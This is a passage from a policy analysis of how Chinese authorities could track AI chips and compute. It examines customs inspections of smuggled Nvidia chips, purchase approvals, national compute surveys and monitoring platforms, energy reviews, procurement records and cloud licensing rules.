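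The evidence that customs can find hidden chips is much weaker. The inspections show that customs can put trained officers in the right ports, and an officer who opens a server can usually identify what is in it. But without figures for shipments opened and chips found, nobody outside the government can estimate how much the officers miss. They do miss some chips or let some pass. Three of AsiaOne's sources said that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. The price of an H200 server there roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, which suggests that the unofficial supply fell well short of demand. Tighter checks or growing demand could have caused the shortfall.

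The crackdown may also have made customs records worse. Importers who declare chips honestly can now lose the whole shipment, so those who used to write "H100 server" have a reason to write something else. Beijing could have kept better records of foreign chips by letting them in and asking importers for details, as it does with cars.

### What the approvals reveal about demand

The purchase approvals give regulators information that customs officers do not have. A company that wants H200s has to state how many it needs and what it will do with them, so the government knows this, as well as who will own the chips, before they arrive. If officials apply the same procedure to all the leading developers, they can compare the requests and see who is planning a large training run.

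Officials should not take the requested numbers at face value, though, because a company that expects to receive only a fraction of its request has an incentive to ask for more than it needs. By one account, Chinese customers ordered twice as many RTX Pro 5500s as Nvidia could make for the whole world in 2027, and some of that demand is probably inflated. A request also covers only a company's next purchase. Unless officials ask what the company already has, they cannot tell whether 10,000 H200s would be its main training cluster or a small addition to it.

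Beijing has limited how many H200s ByteDance and Tencent can each bring into the mainland, but as far as the reporting shows, it has not limited their total compute. The H200 limit would slow training at a company that had no other chips. With 10,000 H200s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take about nine and a half months. But ByteDance and Tencent have other chips and can rent more abroad. Customs also has no way of checking, after the chips leave the port, whether a company uses them for training as it promised.

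### Chips that entered earlier

Officials cannot learn where the older chips are from the inspections or the approvals. The H20s that Nvidia sold before April 2025, and most of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate, had probably arrived before the inspections began.

The review of past declarations could help investigators trace part of this stock. For each shipment declared as computers, customs should have the importer's company code, the price, the county of destination and sometimes the final user. Investigators could search for expensive servers and ask each importer for its sales records. This would work best for large companies that imported hardware for their own use. If a trader had resold its servers, investigators would have to follow the invoices from buyer to buyer, and would lose track of the servers at any sale without an invoice. They would also miss servers declared as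 toys. The Financial Times described the review as a search for false declarations and did not report that anyone was using the results to compile a register of chips.

### Protection, bargaining or smuggling

How far customs would pursue such a search depends on why Beijing tightened border checks. The wish to protect Chinese chipmakers explains most of what it did. Before the September order, regulators summoned Huawei, the chip designer Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu to report how their processors compared with the Nvidia chips on sale in China, and concluded that the Chinese processors were as good or better, according to Wu and colleagues. Inspectors first targeted chips that were legal under American law. Beijing has also discussed making companies buy a quota of domestic chips before they can import foreign ones, according to Reuters.

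The restrictions might instead be a way of bargaining with Washington. The Standard raised this possibility in January, along with protectionism and indecision. Beijing changed its position on the H200 at least twice that month and never explained why, which would be consistent with bargaining. But the US had already agreed to the sales, and the published accounts do not identify a concession that Beijing wanted in return for accepting them. By November, Beijing had held back large imports for most of the year.

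The main evidence for an anti-smuggling campaign is the expansion of inspections to all advanced chips and the Tower Research investigation. Both would fit an effort to protect Chinese chipmakers too, since a smuggled B300 takes a sale from Huawei just as a legal H20 does. The Straits Times reports that officials also worry that American chips could be a cybersecurity risk, which would be a reason to keep them out whether or not they were smuggled.

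If the checks are mainly meant to protect Chinese chipmakers, Beijing will probably relax them whenever Chinese chips fall too far short of what its developers need. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the July decision on the H200 as temporary relief from a shortage of training compute, granted by a government that still wanted self-sufficiency. Officials with that aim need to know how many foreign chips are about to arrive and how many Huawei can supply instead, much more than they need a list of the Nvidia chips already in the country.

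## National compute surveys and the automated monitoring system

Customs records don't track chips after they enter China, so the central government has to ask companies which chips they are running. It ordered one survey of computing facilities for 2024 and another in spring 2025, and in 2026 it began collecting the data automatically.

### The two surveys

MIIT ran the 2024 survey through an online register, part of its China Computing Power Platform. In January 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization gave local companies about a week to enter each computing centre with more than 100 standard racks separately and update its details.

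That threshold, 250 kilowatts, is enough to run roughly 140 of Nvidia's B300s, at about 14 kilowatts per eight-chip server. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs about 100 times as much power. A company would have to split such a cluster among 100 or more sites to keep it off the register without lying, and the slow connections between sites would make it poor for training. The Beijing city government's glossary *名词解释* classes sites of up to 100 racks as "edge" data centres, which handle jobs that need a quick response close to the user.

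The 2025 survey covered facilities that were finished, under construction or planned, and included ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Shanghai's notice, dated 17 April, gave companies until 22 April to deliver two stamped paper copies and a USB stick. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization made each company primarily responsible for its own figures and said it would trace errors and hold companies to account. It also forbade companies to leak or sell the data. That secrecy may have made it easier for a company with smuggled chips to answer honestly, since American investigators would want to see the forms.

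Because companies had to report both the number of chips and the share made in China, officials can work out how many foreign chips they declared. Officials could subtract Nvidia's legal sales from that number to estimate how many smuggled chips companies declared, but the result would be unreliable. On ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese customers had legally bought about 1.7 million A800s, H800s and H20s by the survey date. CNAS estimates that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, or 8 percent of that number. If companies had left out a tenth of their legal chips, the omission would have been larger than the number of smuggled chips. A count for each model would be more useful, because Nvidia was never allowed to sell China the H100. The notice does not list chip model among the items to report, but the list ends with "and other content", so the form may have asked for it.

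### Automatic reporting to MIIT

A survey goes out of date quickly when capacity more than doubles in a year. In January 2026 MIIT ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 mainland provinces and at "key computing companies" by the end of the year. According to CCTV's *工业和信息化部：全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (2026), the provinces and companies were to join in two batches, and MIIT wanted better checks on data quality. CCTV did not name the companies or list the indicators that data centres must send.

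MIIT was speeding up an existing plan. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reported that ten provinces had connected their own platforms to the national one by August 2025, and that the plan then was to connect all 31 by 2028. In September 2026, more than a year after the second survey, MIIT's newspaper announced that the platform had achieved unified national monitoring, with provincial platforms from across the country joining it. The article, *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (林, 2026), also acknowledged that the industry had suffered from unclear totals and out-of-date monitoring.

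Connecting a province's platform does not connect every data centre in the province. 林 reports billions of monitoring records, but not the share of the country's chips that they cover. Some sites join by choice. In *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), Shanghai's data bureau and telecoms regulator invited owners of computing capacity to apply to join the city's platforms. Those who joined had to report the type and scale of their capacity, and in return could find customers there. A developer that uses all its own chips would gain little from joining, unlike a cloud company with spare machines.

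### The National Data Administration's platform

The NDA has a separate monitoring and dispatch platform, which it still describes as a test. The platform's display is at the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. Deng Qing, a director there, said in People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) that operators need data on the distribution, workload and utilisation of computing resources to schedule them. The platform covers the ten main data centre clusters in the government's eight "hub" regions and some sites elsewhere.

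By the end of March 2026, facilities with 1.37 million PFLOPS of AI computing capacity had connected to this platform, about 72 percent of the national total of 1.88 million, according to CGTN (2026). Monitored capacity had reached 1.45 million PFLOPS by late August, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), but this was only 66 percent of the national total for June, because data centres were adding capacity faster than the NDA was connecting it. On these figures, unmonitored capacity grew from about 510,000 to 735,000 PFLOPS. The larger figure is equivalent to about 740,000 H100s, enough for 37 clusters of 20,000, although nobody has published how much of this capacity is in large clusters.

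Monitoring gives the NDA little control over what the machines do. According to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule only 110,000 PFLOPS, about 7 percent of the national total at the end of 2025. Scheduling here means sending a customer's job to a suitable data centre, and does not necessarily include the power to stop a job the data centre's owner has started. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that it was still an open question whether the country needed a single scheduling authority.

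MIIT is also building a system of "interconnection nodes" and had approved 17 regional ones by September 2026, according to 郭 (2026) in *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速*. MIIT's *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* gives each computing resource an identifier and provides for real-time data from machines, platforms and applications. But the ministry's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025) limits the system to "public" computing power and aims to connect most of it by 2028. A national "supercomputing internet" links more than 30 further centres, according to 环球网.

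The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, described the result in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026) as separate local networks divided by industry and region. An official who wanted all the information on one developer might have to combine records from several systems that use different identifiers.

### What Xiamen asks data centres to send

The city of Xiamen has published a technical specification for its own platform, and it is much more detailed than anything MIIT or the NDA has released. *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) instructs data centres to send these data every day:

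| Subject | What the data centre sends |
|---|---|
| Each AI chip | An identifier, its server, brand, model and speed |
| Each customer | Name, official company code and industry |
| Each customer's daily use | PFLOPS rented, divided into Chinese and Nvidia chips |
| Each customer's hourly use | How busy the processors, memory, storage and network are |

Data centres also upload their rental contracts, with the price, the dates and a code for the purpose.

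This is close to metering as defined at the start. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 PFLOPS for 90 days and keeps the chips 85 percent busy. Multiplying the three numbers gives 6.6 × 10^24 operations, about a fifteenth of the 10^26 in the former American reporting rule. The true figure would be lower, because a chip can be constantly busy and still calculate at well below its rated speed. But an upper bound is useful for enforcing a cap, because officials can leave a customer alone if the bound is under the limit.

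It is harder to tell from the data what the customer is doing. The contract form has 13 purpose codes, including transport, health care, farming and tourism, but none for training a model. A company training a chatbot would have to choose the nearest one, perhaps "smart business", and might mention the training in the free-text description. The hourly readings are a better clue, because they would show the long, uninterrupted use that is typical of training.

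The data centre also supplies all of this itself. The specification requires encryption and a digital signature, which show who sent the data and that nobody altered them on the way, but not whether they were accurate to begin with. The specification also does not require the manufacturer's serial number for each chip, so officials could not use these records to match a chip to a customs declaration or notice that two data centres had listed the same chip.

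Xiamen's public computing capacity is too small to matter for frontier training. It was 2,660 PFLOPS in April 2026, according to the Fujian government (2026), or about 0.14 percent of the national total. Running at 40 percent of rated speed, all of it would need three years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The specification also sets the facility type to "public" in every report. The specification shows that a Chinese city government can design a usable way to meter rented machines, but no published evidence shows that Beijing receives the same data from Alibaba's or ByteDance's largest clusters.

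### The official total

MIIT and the NDA publish a national total for "intelligent compute", the official term for AI-oriented capacity, measured at 16-bit precision. The table converts this total to H100 equivalents using the chip's rated 16-bit speed of 0.989 PFLOPS.

| End of | Official total (EFLOPS) | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 1.07 |
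| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 |

The latest total, 2,592 EFLOPS, comes from an MIIT press conference reported in 周 and 赵's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026). They report a 146 percent increase over a year, which implies the September 2025 figure. The March figure, 1,882 EFLOPS, comes from an MIIT vice minister, as reported in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

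The total rose by half in the last quarter of 2025, an increase equivalent to about 540,000 H100s, and by less than a fifth in each quarter after that. ChinaTalk estimates that only 904,000 domestic AI chips in all were available by early 2026, and Beijing was discouraging purchases from Nvidia at the time. Part of the jump probably came from better counting, especially as the December figure is the NDA's and the figures before and after it are MIIT's. If so, the earlier totals missed many chips that were already running. Data centres may also have switched on a lot of equipment before the end of the year.

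Journalists have sometimes compared these totals with figures that measure something else. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* compared the March total with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The Top500 uses a more demanding number format, in which the Chinese total would be only 120 to 230 EFLOPS. China has also stopped submitting its best machines, so the ranking doesn't show what the country has.

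### Whether the total includes smuggled chips

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 without smuggled chips, and about 1.9 million with them. The official total for that date was 1.6 million. The government may have counted a bit more than half of the smuggled chips, but these totals alone don't establish that.

These estimates are too imprecise to show whether the official total includes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Added to the 1.2 million, that gives 1.5 million to 2.8 million, so the official total could include every smuggled chip if there were only about 400,000 of them. The estimates for Chinese chips are also imprecise, and ChinaTalk's range is 540,000 wide, which is more than the gap that smuggled chips would have to explain.

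The two totals also measure different things. Epoch AI's estimate covers frontier AI chips, whereas the Beijing glossary's definition of an AI computing centre includes servers built on other processors, such as FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. Old or weak chips could therefore account for the difference even if no chips were smuggled.

Operators may also report different speeds for the same chip. Nvidia advertises the H100 at twice 0.989 PFLOPS, a speed it reaches only when it can skip certain zeros. If every operator had reported speeds like this, the 1.59 million PFLOPS would represent only about 800,000 H100-equivalents, and the government would have missed a third of the legal and domestic chips too. Operators in Xiamen could report such speeds, because the city's form doesn't specify the number format for each chip's speed, and they must enter the maximum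 if the speed is a range.

A comparison with ChinaTalk's estimate is also inconclusive. ChinaTalk puts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China in early 2026, or just under 1.4 million without smuggled chips. The official total for March was 1.9 million, which would fit equally well if the government had counted almost everything or if it had missed the smuggled chips and overstated the rest by 40 percent.

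### Reasons to overstate and to hide

Local governments and data centre operators both have reasons to report high numbers. Shenzhen's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划* set a target of 25 EFLOPS of AI capacity by 2025. Xiamen's data bureau (厦门市数据管理局) offered financing support for projects that built or added at least 100 PFLOPS, roughly 100 H100s. An operator with 90 PFLOPS would be tempted to report 100, and officials with a target to meet would have little reason to object. Some capacity may also be counted twice, because Shanghai sent its survey to both data centre owners and cloud companies, and cloud companies often put their servers in buildings owned by others.

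A company with smuggled chips may prefer to leave them out of its survey answers. It had less to fear from reporting them in April 2025 than it has had since the customs crackdown that autumn. The known penalties for false answers are small. Under the Statistics Law, reprinted in the Beijing statistics bureau's *数字经济统计监测制度* (2026), a company that files false data can be fined up to 500,000 yuan in serious cases. That is about a twelfth of the price of one H200 server on the mainland in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the law applies to the compute surveys. A large developer that depends on officials for permits and chip approvals would worry more about losing their goodwill.

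Site visits would catch some of the false reports, but neither Shanghai's survey notice nor CCTV's account of the 2026 order mentions them. Shanghai's energy inspectors do check computing facilities with more than 800 racks, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026).

### Idle, private and military sites

Even an accurate total would overstate how much computing power is available for frontier training. CAICT found in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that some AI computing centres are much busier than others, and said that those led by local governments or state-owned investors in particular needed to be more useful. The survey recorded the share of racks in use, which would not reveal the problem because a rack full of switched-off servers could count as occupied.

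CAICT also writes that training a large base model takes a centre with 10,000 high-end chips, while centres of a few hundred PFLOPS are enough for small models. Limiting frontier training would therefore mean monitoring far fewer centres than limiting all training. CCPIT reports 42 "large intelligent computing clusters" at the end of 2025. If those include most of the sites that could train a frontier model, inspectors could visit all 42 in a few weeks, and the unreliable figures from hundreds of smaller centres would hardly matter.

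The surveys may miss the most important computing facilities. The 2025 survey was supposed to cover all AI computing facilities built in Shanghai, with no stated exception for a company's private cluster. But the notice was addressed to telecom operators, computing-infrastructure companies, cloud companies "and others", and a developer that doesn't rent out computing power could argue that it was none of these. The notice doesn't list the armed forces, which would be unlikely to tell a city commission how many chips they have.

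MIIT could extend its monitoring to private clusters by including the leading developers among its "key computing companies". If it does not, a developer that registered its cluster honestly would tell the ministry where the site is and perhaps how many chips it holds, but officials would get no hourly readings. They also could not use customers' bills or contracts to learn what the chips are doing, because a private cluster has no outside customers.

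## Data centre approvals, power supply and public tenders

A company that trains only on its own chips may stay out of the monitoring platforms, but it still needs a building and a large power supply. To get them, it has to give information to several offices.

| Step | What the company discloses | Who normally keeps the record |
|---|---|---|
| Project filing or approval | Owner, location, investment, scale and planned dates | Local development and reform commission |
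| Energy conservation review | Layout, equipment and expected yearly energy use | County, prefecture or provincial officials, depending on size |
| Grid connection | Substation, voltage and transformers, then metered use | The grid company |
| Land and environmental permits | The plot, the buildings and emissions, such as those of backup generators | Local land and environment bureaus |

The central government owns the two main grid companies, so it could get their meter readings without going through local officials. Western Inner Mongolia is an exception, because the regional government owns the grid company there.

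Beijing also wants large data centres built in its eight national hubs, but companies can build elsewhere. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai, which are not hubs, have approved some of the largest known plans for Nvidia chips.

### The energy review

The energy review produces the most detailed of these records. A national rule makes the review a condition for building and operating a project, according to UNEP's *Decree of the National Development and Reform Commission*, and provinces write their own versions of the rule. Inner Mongolia, one of the hubs, divides the review work by expected energy use in its *内蒙古自治区固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025). The table converts its thresholds from tonnes of coal to constant power, and then to the number of H100s that this power could run at 1.25 kilowatts each, ignoring cooling.

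| Yearly energy use (tonnes of coal) | Constant power | H100s | Who reviews the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Under 0.9 MW | Up to 740 | Nobody, but the company files a declaration |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.9 to 4.6 MW | Up to 3,700 | County |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 4.6 to 9.3 MW | Up to 7,400 | Prefecture |
| Above 10,000 | Above 9.3 MW | More than 7,400 | Regional government |
| Above 500,000, in key sectors | Above about 190 MW | More than 150,000 | NDRC |

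The NDRC's threshold is lower than it looks, because for the largest projects officials can also count the coal that power stations burn to supply them. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would still come to only about 27,000 tonnes of coal, so the regional government would normally review it rather than the NDRC.

Applicants describe the site's layout, equipment and meters, and sign a promise that the report is true. They may not split a project to get a more lenient review. The rules do not require them to name the chips.

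Officials also get information after they approve a project. During construction, the owner has to apply again if the scale or the main equipment changes. Once the site is running, local officials can order changes if it uses over 10 percent more energy than they approved. Prefectures regularly send the regional commission their decisions and the energy use of operating sites. The rules don't describe a similar routine report to Beijing, so the NDRC might have to ask for one.

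A company that puts new servers in an existing building may also need a review. Shaanxi's *陕西省固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025) covers projects that only involve buying equipment, and counts them as started once the equipment has arrived and installation has begun.

The biggest gap in these records is projects that involve state secrets. In Inner Mongolia, such projects need neither an energy report nor a declaration, so a secret military cluster would not appear. Some development zones have passed a review for the whole area, and officials there accept a written promise from all but the largest projects.

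Enforcement can also be light. In late 2025 the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform randomly selected projects to check whether they had followed the energy review rules. The sample included at least two data centres, which the commission checked online on the same day without finding violations, according to its *北京市发展和改革委员会2025年第四季度固定资产投资项目节能审查双随机执法检查结果*.

### Yearly energy inspections

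MIIT has local officials inspect the energy use of large data centres already running. Its manual for these inspections, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), covers sites with at least 3,000 standard racks and suggests adding other heavy users that consume at least 10 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 1.1 megawatts.

The inspection form is better than Shanghai's compute survey for finding AI clusters because it records the workload. The owner states whether it rents out racks, sells computing or uses the site itself, what share of the servers have graphics processors, and what the site is mainly used for. The manual's examples of main uses include AI training and AI inference. The province then sends MIIT a table that includes each site's server types and main use, so the ministry could pick out every inspected site whose owner says the site is used to train AI.

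The weakness is that inspectors concentrate on energy. They check meters, bills and the calculation of efficiency, but the manual includes no check of whether the servers are being used as the owner reported. The form has no space for tenants' names. One table has a column for equipment models, but an owner could list only chillers and transformers there, and the summary sent to MIIT leaves the models out.

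Shanghai also inspects smaller sites. Its threshold is 800 racks, equal to 2 megawatts of equipment, which is enough for roughly 1,100 B300s. The city's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2025年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2025) had already set this threshold. The 2026 notice from 上海市经济和信息化委员会 names 94 such sites by owner and building, including two buildings of an AI computing centre owned by the Chinese AI company SenseTime. All 94 had to report on their energy efficiency by 11 September. Another 17 sites, including one of Alibaba's buildings and part of a Tencent AI centre, had to follow MIIT's more detailed manual. Officials decide which sites to visit after reading the reports.

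A Shanghai official can therefore use the list to find the city's large data centres without satellite images. But the list also includes a futures exchange's data centre and many telecom buildings, and the official can't tell from the names alone which sites hold AI chips.

### Official papers that name restricted chips

The energy rules don't require companies to name their chips, but some official documents name them anyway. In July 2025 Bloomberg published an analysis of investment approvals, tender documents and company filings from western China, according to TipRanks' *Chinese firms look to install over 115,000 Nvidia AI chips, Bloomberg says*. In the last quarter of 2024, local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 data centres intended to use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*.

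About 70 percent of the capacity, about 80,500 H100s and H200s, was to go into one state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The servers alone would need about 100 megawatts. Even if cooling and networking added 50 percent, the site would need about 150 megawatts, less than the 190 megawatts at which the NDRC gets involved under the current rules. The other 38 sites would average about 900 chips each, so in Inner Mongolia a county could have reviewed many of them.

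These approvals show what the owners planned to install, which may be very different from what they got. The plans added up to four fifths of the number of chips that CNAS thinks smugglers brought into China in 2024. US officials doubted that China could obtain so many, and Nvidia said that smuggled products were no basis for an efficient data centre, according to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Bloomberg confirmed that there was a construction site outside Yiwu's county town, and officials in Beijing could have sent an inspector there to check whether the chips had arrived.

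Public tenders are more specific because buyers have to say what they want. For *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, C4ADS read six and a half months of procurement contracts and found 56 restricted chips at universities and research institutes. The chips cost an average of about 213,000 yuan each. The buyers were in at least six cities, and many of the sellers were regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

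One buyer was MIIT's research institute, CAICT. It bought four A100s for a communications management platform almost three years, or possibly longer, after the US restricted the chip. MIIT therefore had a documented example of a restricted chip inside its own organisation. C4ADS says its total is almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in the documents.

Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers and concluded that the grey market was already supplying H200s in China before Trump allowed their sale (*Nvidia H200 AI Chips Impact Chinese University Recruitment of Top Talent*, 2025). It reported that a company owned by the Binhai county government in Jiangsu had asked for 48 servers in July 2025, which would contain 384 H200s at eight chips per server. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network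 of 374 companies. Many of the notices named Nvidia products, and the armed forces had published them through their own official channels.

A single tender can give the chip's model, the buyer, the supplier, the price and the purpose, which is more than any permit does. But tenders only reveal purchases by public bodies, and companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek do not have to publish one when they buy servers. The chips C4ADS found would fit into only seven servers. Tenders are therefore good evidence that the state could have known about some restricted chips, but they are almost no help in estimating how many others there are.

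### The ban in state-funded data centres

In autumn 2025 Beijing gave officials a reason to ask about foreign chips directly. The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) cites two sources who told Reuters that new data centres that had received any state money were to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips and cancel plans to buy more. Officials were to decide on projects further along case by case.

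The ban could reach very widely, because most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, according to investingLive's *China stipulates that state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips* (2025). TechInformed reported that Reuters had found that AI data centre projects had received more than $100 billion of state money since 2021. However, Kaohoon International's *China Orders State-Funded Data Centers to Drop Foreign AI Chips* described the ban's final scope as unclear.

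The reports do not describe how officials checked compliance. To apply the rule, officials would need to know whether a project had state money, how far construction had got, and whether the owner had installed or ordered foreign chips. An owner who wanted to keep foreign chips in a half-built centre would have to disclose them and ask for permission. If officials kept this information, they would have a list of foreign chips at unfinished, state-funded sites, including chips from the grey market.

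Such a list would have been incomplete from the start and would have gone out of date quickly. The order covered only new projects built with state money, so older data centres and privately funded ones had nothing to report. It also gave owners a reason to deny having foreign chips. Owners who obeyed and removed their chips could sell them, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that officials tracked where the chips went.

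### What electricity use can show

Chinese computing facilities used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about 1.6 percent of the country's electricity, according to Cao Xueqin of the Chinese Institute of Electronics in *开展零碳算力设施建设，支撑碳达峰碳中和目标达成* (2026). Consumption had grown by more than 10 percent a year since 2021. This total covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and it cannot be used to detect smuggling. If 660,000 smuggled H100s ran all year, they would use about 7 billion kilowatt-hours before cooling, less than half the amount by which data centres' consumption now rises in a typical year.

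Data on electricity use is much more useful for a single site. A grid company will notice a customer that draws the 25 megawatts needed for 20,000 H100s. But the same power could run about 14,000 B300s, which can do at least as much as 35,000 H100s, or web servers with no AI chips. Even officials who know that a site trains AI could underestimate its compute by almost half if they judge by power use alone and assume it has H100s.

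Power readings are more useful for ruling sites out. On the assumptions used so far, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 87 million kilowatt-hours on H100s and about 49 million on B300s, before cooling. In Inner Mongolia, a site small enough for a county to review uses less than the equivalent of 5,000 tonnes of coal a year, which is at most 41 million kilowatt-hours. An official looking for a run of that size could therefore start by excluding those sites. This would fail if the developer split the run among several sites or used a less precise number format, which takes less energy.

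Small clusters are hard to detect inside large sites. In Inner Mongolia, a data centre with approval for 25 megawatts could add 2.5 megawatts, enough for up to 2,000 H100s, without exceeding the 10 percent margin. If it also replaced old servers, its power use might not rise at all. Some sites will also get electricity directly from a wind or solar farm. Cao writes that national policy gives computing facilities priority for such connections. Officials who looked only at what these sites bought from the grid would underestimate their power use.

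Monthly electricity bills show how heavily a data centre is used but give little idea of what it is computing. Hourly readings would help, but they would not identify the customer in a data centre that rents out its machines.

### Local officials and the first record

The people who create most of these records also compete for investment. Chongqing's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) sets a 2027 target of 100,000 PFLOPS of AI capacity that the city can schedule, and supports companies that build clusters of 10,000 chips in Xinjiang. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that Jiujiang, in Jiangxi, subsidises computing and electricity and has spent more than half of a 2 billion yuan fund that prioritises power and computing projects. Officials in such cities have little reason to question an energy report or ask where the chips will come from.

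Local governments have little reason to hide big projects. They will probably exaggerate a data centre's size if they want credit for attracting it, and the approvals in western China openly named restricted chips. Poor reviews are a more likely problem than secret sites, and Inner Mongolia's rules allow the region to suspend a prefecture's power to conduct reviews if their quality is low.

Beijing has tried to restrain local building for other reasons. Fortune reported that an NDRC official promised in August 2025 to avoid "disorderly competition" in AI, and Trivium China (2026), a research firm, notes repeated warnings to local officials about wasteful data centres. Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) reports rumours in July 2026 that the NDRC and MIIT had circulated guidance on which data centres local governments may build, and adds that Beijing does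 not want them to build without approval. If the rumours are true, Beijing probably suspects that some local governments have been skipping the approvals that its own records depend on.

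## Cloud licences, real-name rules and rented machines

Building and power records identify the company that runs a data centre, but usually not the tenants who use its machines. The tenants' names are in rental contracts and bills, and Chinese law already gives officials several ways to ask for them.

### Who rents out machines

A developer can rent chips from a large cloud company such as Alibaba or from a state-owned telecom carrier. It can also rent from a smaller firm that keeps its own servers in someone else's building, or through a broker that matches customers with spare machines.

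A few companies dominate the cloud market. Alibaba had 36 percent of mainland spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Huawei 16 percent and Tencent 9 percent, according to the research firm Omdia, as reported by GMT8 Press (2026). These shares cover ordinary computing as well as AI. For AI computing services, CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) names Alibaba, China Telecom, China Mobile, Huawei and Tencent as the largest providers and estimates that the market exceeded 130 billion yuan in 2025. About 50 billion yuan of that came from consumer services such as cloud PCs, which have little to do with training models.

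Brokers make it harder to tell which data centre a customer is using. Shenzhen's city platform, for example, gives customers access to more than 130 pools of machines around the country, with over 17,000 PFLOPS of AI capacity. CAICT describes a start-up that used the platform to train a large model on machines in Guizhou, a province in the south-west. Officials in Guizhou could have found the machines easily enough, but the data centre's records might have listed only the platform as the customer.

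### One rack in Shanghai

In a recent Shanghai case involving even more companies, a firm called Shanghai Shuoyao installed a GB300 NVL72, an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, in a data centre known as the Yangtze River Delta Project. It then offered the hardware as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan from Shanghai Innovation Bank, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Business Times. The US has never allowed anyone to ship these chips to China without a licence.

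The contracts would therefore look roughly like this:

| Company | Its connection to the rack |
|---|---|
| Shanghai Shuoyao | Bought the rack and borrowed against it |
| Shanghai Innovation Bank | Can claim the rack if Shuoyao does not repay |
| The data centre | Provides the space, power and cooling |
| The user, whom the published accounts do not name | Runs jobs on the chips |

Shuoyao may use the rack itself, but it calls itself a service provider to Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that rents out chips in Southeast Asia, according to Slashdot's *Chinese Data Center Tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent hardware to the site.

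A second firm at the same data centre, Shanghai Kezhan, borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing company wholly owned by a Shanghai government agency. The loan documents described a server with Nvidia's GB200 chips. Bloomberg concluded that some lenders, including state-linked ones, apparently knew restricted chips were in the country and were willing to lend against them, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026).

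These loan papers are more specific than any official record discussed so far. The documents on the GB300 rack, which reached Chinese regulators in November 2026, gave its serial number. Bloomberg looked the number up in a public warranty database, as a Chinese official could have done, and traced the rack to Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled it. Lenders want to identify their collateral, so other loan files may well contain serial numbers too. Searching such files for Nvidia's product names might turn up many restricted chips, but it would miss any that the owner had paid for in cash. It also wouldn't identify the user, because a bank has less reason to ask who rents the machine than who owes it money.

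### Licences for data centres and clouds

Companies that offer server hosting, cloud infrastructure or data centre services in China need a telecom licence known as B11, according to Sabio's commercial guide *What is China's B11 (IDC) License and Who Needs One?* The licence gives MIIT and its provincial offices a list of providers and a way to put pressure on them, because a provider that refused to answer questions about its customers would risk its business.

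The licence fits some ways of renting out AI chips better than others. Under MIIT's 2015 catalogue of telecom services, a data centre business provides rooms, supporting facilities and security. CAICT treats AI computing services as a separate activity. Shanghai has been asking platforms that send jobs to other companies' machines to file as a new type of business, which suggests officials did not think the old categories covered them well. A firm that leases a rack to a single customer might argue it rents out equipment and provides no telecom service. A developer that trains on its own chips has no outside customers, so it has no obvious need for the licence.

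Since 2012 MIIT has also required licensed data centres to run an information security system that connects to the telecom regulator's own. Officials designed these systems to police websites, not to count accelerators. They cover customers, internet addresses, domain names and access logs, and would be good for finding out who runs an illegal website in a given building.

### Identity checks and logs

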